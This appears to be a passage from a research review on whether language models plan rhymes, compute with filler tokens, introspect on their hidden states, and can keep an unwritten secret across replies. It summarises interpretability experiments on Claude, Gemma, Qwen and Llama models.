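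To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a reasonable rate given that it normally rhymes 60% of the time. They count this as forward planning.

The words in between changed too, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. The researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish each line while they kept steering. The model used the new rhyme equally often for both lines. When they stopped steering, it finished the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

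This can be reconciled with the regeneration test, because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. Once the steering stopped, the model could look back at "stayed" and rhyme with it. The 60% figure shows that looking back usually has more influence than the words in between, but those words may still favour the new rhyme a little. Maar and colleagues would detect even a weak preference, because in their test the model had only the second line.

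The comparison under continued steering is harder to dismiss, because the new rhyme appeared less than half the time, which left room for a line that led up to it to make it more common. One possible explanation is that the intervention was incomplete. The researchers say their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so both the original rhyme and the new one may have influenced the steered lines.

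Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a specific rhyme word before writing it. For example, it had a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features of this kind in 100 excerpts from children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word. The larger models also wrote phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

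In Gemma 2 9B, too, the rhyme seems to have most of its effect in the last few words. Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, which each carry out their own attention step within a layer. Giving only these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect word choice towards the end of the second.

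### When the rhyme moves to the line break

The planned words in Claude appeared at the line break. This is a better place to look for a plan than the last word of the first line, where a model has to represent that word's sound whether or not it is planning. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. Gemma 3 had this gap at every size, and the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters had no clear gap.

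Patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to rhyme with, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt included the first few words of the second line. They copied a hidden state from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and took 20 samples per pair. In one successful case, they replaced the hidden state for "doom" with the one for "dread" at the last word of the first line, and the model ended the couplet with "a creaking bed".

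In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but quickly stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break started to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though the probes could decode the rhyme there.

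The crossover in Gemma makes sense if attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Changing the line break below that layer has little effect because attention then copies in the original rhyme. Changing the last word above that layer is too late because attention has already copied the rhyme.

Ma and Rui identified five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that do most of this copying. Three of them attend almost only from the line break to the last word. When the researchers changed what all five heads read from that word, the other rhyme appeared in 57% of samples, close to the 63% they got by replacing the whole state. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

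Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, but not in the other models they tested. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break and Gemma 2 9B does. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma's tokenizer splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen's and Llama's treat them as one, but patching the line break in Gemma 3 12B never changed the rhyme, even at all layers at once. Ma and Rui leave open what makes the 27B model different.

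Some evidence suggests that the copy at the line break is used for the next line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't active at the line break in this way.

Even in Gemma, the line break may store a rhyme sound rather than a specific word. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their results don't distinguish between the two. In Claude, the line break had features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma between two words with the same rhyme, "light" and "night". This changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, which was a weaker effect than steering between rhyme groups. They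 suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

### Early layers and early words

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that the Claude finding replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The July 2026 revision withdrew an important part of that claim.

The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and added one for "around", one token position at a time. At nearly every position, this left the probability of "around" at about 5 in 100 million, but at the last token of the prompt it raised the probability to 46%. In Llama, the probability of the injected word "that" reached 78%.

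Like Claude's chart, this one has a single spike, but it comes immediately before the rhyming word, whereas Claude's came at the line break, a whole line earlier. If a model improvises its rhymes, we would expect an intervention to work only immediately before the word. Jacopin's later controls also showed that random features tend to have their largest effect at the last token, although that effect is much smaller, so the spike's position is little evidence for or against planning.

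Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in an early layer, attention heads maintain that commitment, and no later layer reverses it. "Early" refers to the network's layers, not to positions in the text, so a model can commit to "around" partway through its layers and write it in the same forward pass without having planned anything.

The evidence that a commitment can't be reversed is also thin. In a test of factual recall in Llama, Jacopin replaced the hidden states for the subject of a sentence. Replacing them in the bottom four layers changed 22.5% of predictions, while replacing them in the top four changed none. The model may have finished using the subject's hidden states by then, as with the last word in Gemma 3 27B. If so, the replacement came too late to have an effect, which doesn't show that the answer itself had become fixed.

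The paper also reports that six methods without transcoders, including activation patching, never redirected a rhyme. The tests of these methods counted a success only when the target became the most probable word, while the transcoder test counted any rise in the target's probability. The revised version limits its conclusion to those six methods, because Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes with simple averages.

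A model has nothing to plan when the prompt stops just before the final word. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. Steering at the line break mostly put the injected word at the start of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word, "Around", and keeps the old rhyme.

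When Jacopin left out every line that contained the injected word, Gemma wrote 17 lines with the new rhyme without steering and none with steering. With those lines included, steering seemed to change some rhymes, as the count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of these lines only repeated the injected word or ended in a word that rhymed with it.

The patching test doesn't depend on the choice of features. Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed. The test could have detected an effect of about 1.4% or more. The two states did differ, so the line break contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model hardly used it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in the smaller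 Gemma 3 models.

### What steering at the rhyme word can show

Changing the first line could predictably change a later word even if the first line held no plan, contrary to what Maar and colleagues reason. As noted earlier, changing the hidden state at the rhyme word may only give the model a different word to rhyme with. A model that used the rhyme word only when it reached the end of the next line would also produce the new rhyme.

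Most of the other results support this explanation. In Qwen and Llama, the rhyme depends on the last word, not the line break. In Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, Qwen attends to earlier text late in the second line. Gemma 3 27B also uses its copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues found that it could still rhyme when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both.

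The explanation doesn't cover the regeneration test, though. If a model looked back only when it reached the last word, the earlier words wouldn't depend on the rhyme. They do, at least weakly, so the model must use the rhyme sooner. But it doesn't have to choose and store a rhyming word in advance to do that. At "enduring", Gemma could look back at "brick" and favor words that make a good rhyme easier to reach, then do the same at the next word, which would lead the line towards a rhyme.

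Jacopin also questions how reliable the steering is. The same kind of vector cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30% but raised Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points. This replication isn't a close match, because Jacopin always steered about 80% of the way up the network, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually a lower one for the last word.

Whether planning is universal therefore depends on what counts as planning. The regeneration results make it likely that in all of these models the rhyme influences at least the last few words before it. Far fewer models store the rhyme at the line break and use it from there, and the best evidence for this comes from two Gemma models. None of the studies shows an open model choosing a particular rhyme word before it starts the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit" and "habit". The studies also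 tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen saw signs that planning was getting stronger in the largest models they tested.

| Study | Models | Method | Position tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing features | Each word of the couplet; each step of the programs | Improvises the carrot couplet; plans in 13 of 60 programming tasks |
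| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering and regeneration | Last word of the first line; line break | Some backward planning in all; strong line-break effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Circuits and changes to rhyme features | End of the first line | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and patching | Last word of the first line; line break | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme at the line break |
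| Jacopin, on prolepsis | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Steering with transcoder features | Every token of a prompt that stops before the rhyme | Works only next to the rhyme, so compatible with improvisation |
| Jacopin, follow-up | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Steering; patching in Gemma 2 2B only | Line break, with a whole line to write | No sign of a planned rhyme at the line break |

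## How much can a model work out or hold in mind without writing it down?

A model that plans a rhyme has to keep one word in mind for about a line. To test how much more a model can do without writing out its work, researchers put filler tokens, which are tokens with no information about the task, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. If the answers improve, the model has done useful work at the filler tokens, which is called hidden computation.

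### Dots in place of reasoning

In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common test questions when given filler tokens than when they answered immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* whether transformers are unable to use filler or these models just hadn't learned to.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first column and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second.

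Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. With lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. With lists of 12, it was right 100% of the time with dots and 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as many rounds.

A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, and each dot can handle one pair. In the method the researchers describe, one layer at the dot's position adds the two strings, and the next layer searches for a third that completes the triple. The last position then only has to check whether any of these searches succeeded.

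They tested whether the dots' positions held such results by freezing every layer except the last attention layer and retraining that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version that the model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough. This is pre-caching by Wu and colleagues' definition, because what the model computes about a pair doesn't help it predict that the next token is another dot.

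The model needed special training to do this. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had all the pair sums written out. When the researchers trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used written examples in which each step depended on an earlier result, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

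### More positions but no longer chains

Filler gives a model more positions to compute at, but unlike written reasoning it doesn't return any results to the bottom layer, because the next token is a dot whatever the model has just worked out. Suppose a model has L layers, and k tokens come between the question and the answer. If each layer can do one step that depends on the step before, the longest possible chain is:

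- with k dots: L steps
- with k written results: (k + 1) × L steps

A 60-layer model can carry out at most 60 sequential steps if it answers immediately, and at most 1,560 if it first writes 25 tokens of reasoning. A real model is unlikely to reach either limit. Adding filler dots before the answer doesn't raise the 60-step limit.

3SUM suits filler because the model can check all the pairs at the same time. If a problem requires going through every combination of k items from a list of n, a transformer can in principle solve it with nᵏ filler tokens, one for each combination. Filler doesn't help with a long series of reshuffles, like the five-object task that Tirosh and colleagues used, because each reshuffle applies to the result of the last one. Theorists describe this limit using TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. A transformer with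 filler stays within TC⁰ unless the number of filler tokens grows extremely fast with the length of the input. Tracking a long series of reshuffles is thought to lie outside TC⁰.

A second task suggests why repeating a question might help. The model had to count pairs of strings that add up to zero, but a code had shifted all the digits, and the key came only at the end of the list, after the model had processed the list without it. When Pfau and colleagues repeated the list after the key, with dots between the items, the model could apply the key at the new positions. Its best accuracy rose from 79% to 94%, close to the 95% it reached by writing out the decoded list.

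### Filler tokens in large models

Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Ryan Greenblatt has since found that newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, do benefit on some mathematics and multi-step questions, without being trained to use filler. Repeating the problem can also help. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites one of the larger gains. On questions that link three facts, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18% to 34% when a count from 1 to 300 came before the answer.

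Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
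| Letter of an unnamed word | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Linked equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? (shortened) | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, because the model can't work on the question at positions that come before it. Large models don't always benefit. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

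A model can also produce the filler itself. When told to write only filler, Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

### What the dots' positions contain

Brauer and colleagues examined the hidden states at the filler positions with the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer hidden state as if it came from the final layer and so gives a probability for every token. In the two-fact task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

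To test whether the answer depends on these states, the researchers paired questions that add the same number to different facts. In each pair, they replaced the keys and values that the model had cached at 100 dots for the second question with those from the first. On average, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the candidates for the next token, and the model wrote it in 13% of cases. In the equations task, the corresponding answer rose from 236th to 15th, but the model wrote it in only 6% of cases. More often, the replacement led the model to some other wrong answer. The model may rarely write the first question's answer because it can still read the second question.

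In the two-fact task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The model therefore stores particular results at particular dots and reads them from there.

In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with dots as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to spread one ordinary pass through the layers over more positions, which fits the limit on chains of dependent steps. The equations need only a few such steps, few enough for a model with about 60 layers, and the extra positions probably make each step more reliable. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on charts for a single task, and they don't claim that the two ways of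 solving it use different algorithms.

None of this work appears in the transcript, but much of it is visible in the hidden states. The researchers gave another language model the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest across the filler, without the question or the answer. It identified the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. The researchers had chosen tasks whose intermediate results have short names, so a goal or an intention could be much harder to read.

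### Was the word intended?

The filler experiments show models using facts and sums that they computed at earlier positions. A model might also refer back to what it was about to say. In October 2025, Anthropic tested this on its Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

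The experimenter then added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at positions before the reply, without changing the text. The model more often accepted the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Sometimes it gave a reason and then withdrew it.

A model could judge the word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by comparing the word with what it had computed before the reply. The text was the same with and without the vector, so a model that used only the text would have given the same verdict both times. Adding the vector after the reply, during the question about it, had no similar effect. Vectors for unrelated words worked less well, so general disruption doesn't fully explain the change. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

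In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. Lindsey also ran the Claude experiment, so this isn't an independent replication. The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model answered one prompt from a pair and then had to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it reported, the researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's words with those from the other prompt.

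When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the haggis prompt could make it report that someone else had started the answer. This worked for all eight topics at some point in the reply. In the opposite test, someone else had started the answer with "Haggis is", and the model reported this with a probability of 56% to 99% across five topics. After the swap, that probability fell below 1% in four topics and to 16% in the fifth. The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the two only when it has to report who started the answer.

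G. and Lindsey describe the cached states as the model's stored intent. A simpler reading is that the model may be checking whether its answer fits the request, without having stored any intention of its own. The second prompt names haggis, so the swap also changes what the user appears to have asked for. The Claude experiment is better on this point because it added a word that no prompt had mentioned, but it also put the model into a state it would never have reached from the text.

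### Can a model tell that something was added?

Most follow-up work has examined a different part of the Claude study, in which the model had to report whether someone had inserted a "thought" into its hidden states. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was inserted at the best layer and strength.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They added a vector representing a concept to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an exchange whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the concept in the next message. The model could detect the concept only from the cached keys and values of the first exchange.

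With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without a concept to 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without a concept and 39.9% with one. Under the best conditions, the model could often pick the concept from a list of nine, though it was nearly always right about "programming" and never about "cats" or "bread".

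Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from about 50% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt asked a vague question after a long stretch of meaningless text. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Adding a concept also changed the answers to some unrelated questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards "yes" when the model is unsure, although this can't explain how it identified the concept.

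*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also replicated the detection of inserted thoughts in large open models. It found that models can notice something unusual without reliably identifying it, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common words for concrete things. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to a search for anomalies spread over many directions in the hidden state, and found no false alarms across varied prompts. The ability came from the later stages of training.

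A signal that something is unusual carries much less information than a stored word. These replications therefore support the claim that later positions respond to earlier hidden states, but they don't show that models can generally report what those states contain. None of them repeated the test with the unintended word.

### Reading words that the model hasn't written

Inserting a concept into a model can't show what the model holds on its own in its hidden states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens for reading those contents. The logit lens is often unreliable in lower layers because they represent information differently from the top layer. The Jacobian lens improves on it by first translating the hidden state into the form it would have at the top.

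To find the translation, the researchers measure how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the top hidden state at the same position and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L)/∂h(i, ℓ), for positions j ≥ i

They then apply the model's usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here W is the table that turns a top hidden state into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the average includes later positions, the lens finds words the model may write later, as well as the next word. Averaging over many texts also removes effects specific to one context.

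Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for what a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express together. The J-space part of the hidden state accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the middle layers.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tried the lens on Gemma 3-4B with a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. According to the article, the lens works poorly on concepts that take more than one token, and it misses anything the model represents in a form that isn't close to words.

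### Holding one thing in mind while writing another

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers, but the model wrote only the sentence. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" at the same token and, in higher layers, "seven".

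Without any such instruction, the words almost never appeared. They appeared less often when the model was told to ignore the topic than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention the topic. Some of this is priming, because just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it.

The model appears to have worked out the arithmetic problem again in the middle of "crookedly", so "holding in mind" may also be the wrong description here. If it had stored the answer at an earlier token, it would not have needed "nine" at that position. It could redo the problem because the instruction was still in the text.

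In a test similar to the number game, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed that word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the hidden states, the model answered "Rugby". So the word was present and affected the answer before the model wrote it. But the researchers took the reading immediately before the answer and made the swap at every position, so the test doesn't show that the model chose a sport when it read the instruction to think of one.

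### Silent steps and a planned rhyme

The same swaps can change the middle of a chain of reasoning. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word worked in lower layers than swapping the answer, so "spider" was probably a separate step rather than another form of "8".

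Longer chains of reasoning use more layers. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". "Morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does, so the planned rhyme affected the word before it.

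This result adds a newer Claude model to the evidence for planned rhymes, but it comes from only one couplet. The swap covered every position, so unlike the carrot experiment, it can't show that the model relied on what it had computed at the line break. Apart from the rhyme, the only word that changed in the line was the one just before it, as in some of the open models.

### What a model loses without these words

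To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at every token in a range of middle layers, but kept the directions for any word the model was about to write. In the strongest version of the experiment, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage and write fluently.

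With its J-space removed, the model scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at writing sonnets. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as the loss of rhyming poetry. The result is weak evidence about planning, because a model that chose every rhyme at the last moment would still have to find a word that fits both the sound and the sense, and removing the J-space could disrupt that too. Summarizing and translation also suffered, although neither requires a rhyme.

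Writing can replace internal work. On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps and could read back its intermediate results than when it had to answer immediately.

Some information influences the text without passing through the J-space. Given a passage with lines of about equal length, the model broke its own lines at roughly the right column, but the lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked how long the lines were. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but not where it broke its lines. A model could therefore have a plan that the lens doesn't show, if following it has become routine.

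### How much carries forward, and how far

Within a single text, models carry forward results they never wrote down. Gurnee and colleagues found some of the attention heads that move J-space words from one position to later ones. When they turned off the 1% of middle-layer heads that seemed best suited to this, the model reported an inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Turning off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce that rate.

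A model seems able to hold only a few unrelated things in mind at once. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. With a list of animals, the lens showed nearly all of them, including ones the model hadn't reached yet, so the model was probably representing the category and not the individual entries. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words, though the model could still look them up in the text.

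In a commentary invited by Anthropic, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the global workspace, their theory of how the brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. They call the finding a landmark but have several reservations. An estimate of 25 concepts at once seemed high to them, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The tests with word lists partly resolved this concern, because many of the 25 words turned out to be aspects of one idea.

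Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence that a concept enters the J-space completely or not at all, as they believe happens in conscious perception. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a blend of two country names. The lower layers represented both in proportion to the mixture, while the middle layers settled on one. Dehaene and Naccache still don't think this point has been fully demonstrated.

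Dehaene and Naccache's reservation about feedback matters more for planning. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought active without new input, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once. They note that the layers can stand in for a short series of steps, and that a model producing text has a loop through the tokens it writes. The model can't use that loop for reasoning it doesn't write down.

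Except in experiments where researchers inserted or transplanted something, all these unwritten results followed from the text. The concept that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to Qwen's first exchange existed only in the cache. If the software had deleted that cache and rebuilt it from the text, the model would have had nothing to detect.

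## Why can a choice that was never written down not survive into the next reply?

In the number game, a model confirms that it has thought of a number and then answers questions about it. The number appears nowhere in the text, so it is natural to conclude that it can't affect the answers. The full argument is:

1. The next reply depends only on the model's weights, the transcript (all the text the model is given) and fresh chance, meaning the random draws the software makes while it produces that reply.
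2. The choice is in none of these.
3. So the choice cannot constrain the next reply.

The first premise is true of an ordinary chat system. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the model as a mathematical function that the software applies repeatedly to a growing sequence of tokens, with the random seed as another input. Only the sequence passes from one application to the next.

A model can also lose a choice that it did write down. Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and chat software often deletes it before the next message. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) shows a game in which Gemini 3's reasoning settled on "GALAXY" as the secret word. One turn later, the model told the user that the word had no A, and its reasoning now gave the word as "JUNGLE". The software had apparently deleted the reasoning that contained the first choice.

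The second premise is less certain. A choice that was never written down can still be inferred from the transcript, as "accountant" can be inferred from a description of the job. If the model makes the same choice every time, the weights may also contain it.

A model can avoid contradicting itself without having chosen a number. People also tend to assume, wrongly, that the conclusion means a model with no recorded number will eventually contradict itself.

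The word "survive" is slightly misleading. If a model is asked to silently pick a number and its whole reply is "Ready", the only random draw so far picked that word, not a number, so there was no random choice to lose.

### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. A user and an agent take turns. In round t the user sends xₜ and the agent replies yₜ, and the public history Hₜ consists of all their messages so far. The theorem uses four definitions:

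- Public-only chat agent: an agent that draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the public history and the new message, yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- Private state interactive task: a task in which the agent privately chooses a secret s from a set D at the start, and a fixed rule then dictates each reply, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and the rule gives the positions of each guessed letter.
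- Consistency: for some fixed secret s in D, every reply is the one that the rule dictates.
- Secrecy: until the rules of the game give the secret away, at least one other secret in D still fits the history.

The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that two secrets, s and s′, both still fit the history.
2. The user can then send a message for which the rule dictates one reply for s and a different reply for s′.
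3. To be consistent, the agent must give the first reply if the true secret is s and the second if it is s′.
4. The history is the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same probabilities.
5. Those probabilities can't make the first reply certain and also make the second reply certain.

Suppose an agent is asked to pick a number from 1 to 4 without revealing it, and replies "Ready". All four numbers still fit the conversation history. If the user then asks "Is it 1?", the agent must always answer "yes" if it picked 1 and always answer "no" if it picked 2. But an agent that sees only the history has the same probability of answering "yes" whichever number it picked, so it cannot meet both requirements.

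The proof depends on the phrase "the true secret" in step 3, which assumes that either secret could be the true one and that one of them already is. Consistency requires neither assumption, only that the replies fit some secret. The secrecy condition adds little, because an agent that gives only the replies the rules dictate can't reveal more than those replies do. As worded, the theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a public-only agent can't be consistent, and two simple agents are counterexamples to that claim.

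### An agent that always picks the same word

Suppose an agent uses the word "planet" in every game of Hangman. When the user guesses A, the agent shows an A in third place. It needs only the public history to do this, and all its replies fit "planet". After that first guess, "shadow" and "orange" also fit, so the history doesn't reveal the secret. This agent meets both of Baldelli and colleagues' conditions.

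The proof fails for this agent because its secret is never "shadow", and it doesn't need to be able to give the replies for a word it never picks. Its choice is stored in the weights, which are the same in every reply, so the choice persists from one reply to the next.

The word isn't much of a secret, because anyone who has played twice will know it. But the definition of secrecy is based only on the history of the current game. To exclude this agent, the theorem would have to require that the secret can differ between games.

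### An agent that decides as it goes

The second agent never picks a number in advance. Before each answer, it works out from the transcript which numbers are still possible. It then says "yes" with a probability equal to the share of those numbers for which "yes" would be true. If the user asks for the number, it names one of the remaining numbers at random. This table shows one game with a number from 1 to 4:

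| Question | Still possible | Chance of "yes" | Answer drawn | Possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it greater than 2? | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2/4 | yes | 3, 4 |
| Is it odd? | 3, 4 | 1/2 | no | 4 |
| Is it 4? | 4 | 1 | yes | 4 |

This lazy agent can't contradict itself. It never says "yes" if that would rule out every remaining number, and the same goes for "no", so at least one number always fits every answer so far. The agent also keeps its secret until the answers leave only one possibility, so it meets both conditions too.

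The user can't tell this agent from an honest player, even by playing many games. An honest player who picks a number at random gives the three answers in the table only if the number is 4, which has a probability of 1/4. The lazy agent gives them with a probability of 2/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. The two probabilities are equal for any series of questions. If the answers leave first C₁ numbers, then C₂, and so on down to Cₖ, the lazy agent's probability of giving them is

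C₁/4 × C₂/C₁ × … × Cₖ/Cₖ₋₁ = Cₖ/4

This is also the probability that an honest player's number is among the Cₖ that remain. The method also works if some numbers are more popular than others, as long as the agent weights each number by its popularity.

For this agent, the proof fails in a different way. When the user asks the question, both secrets are possible but neither is the true one yet, and the answer helps determine which one will be.

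Training on text pushes a language model towards the lazy method. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, point out that the model learns to match everyone who might have written the text so far, rather than one particular writer. Their example is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the assistant has said it has made its choice. Some of the players who could have written that line chose rock, some paper and some scissors, so the best prediction gives each option a probability equal to the share of players who chose it. In the number game, the same reasoning gives exactly the lazy agent's probabilities, because an honest player's answers follow those probabilities.

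A real model may not come close to this ideal. To play lazily, it has to work out what remains possible at every question. That is easy with four numbers. In Hangman, a host who has written the word down only has to look at it, but a lazy host would have to compare the pattern with a whole dictionary after every guess.

### What the argument does prove

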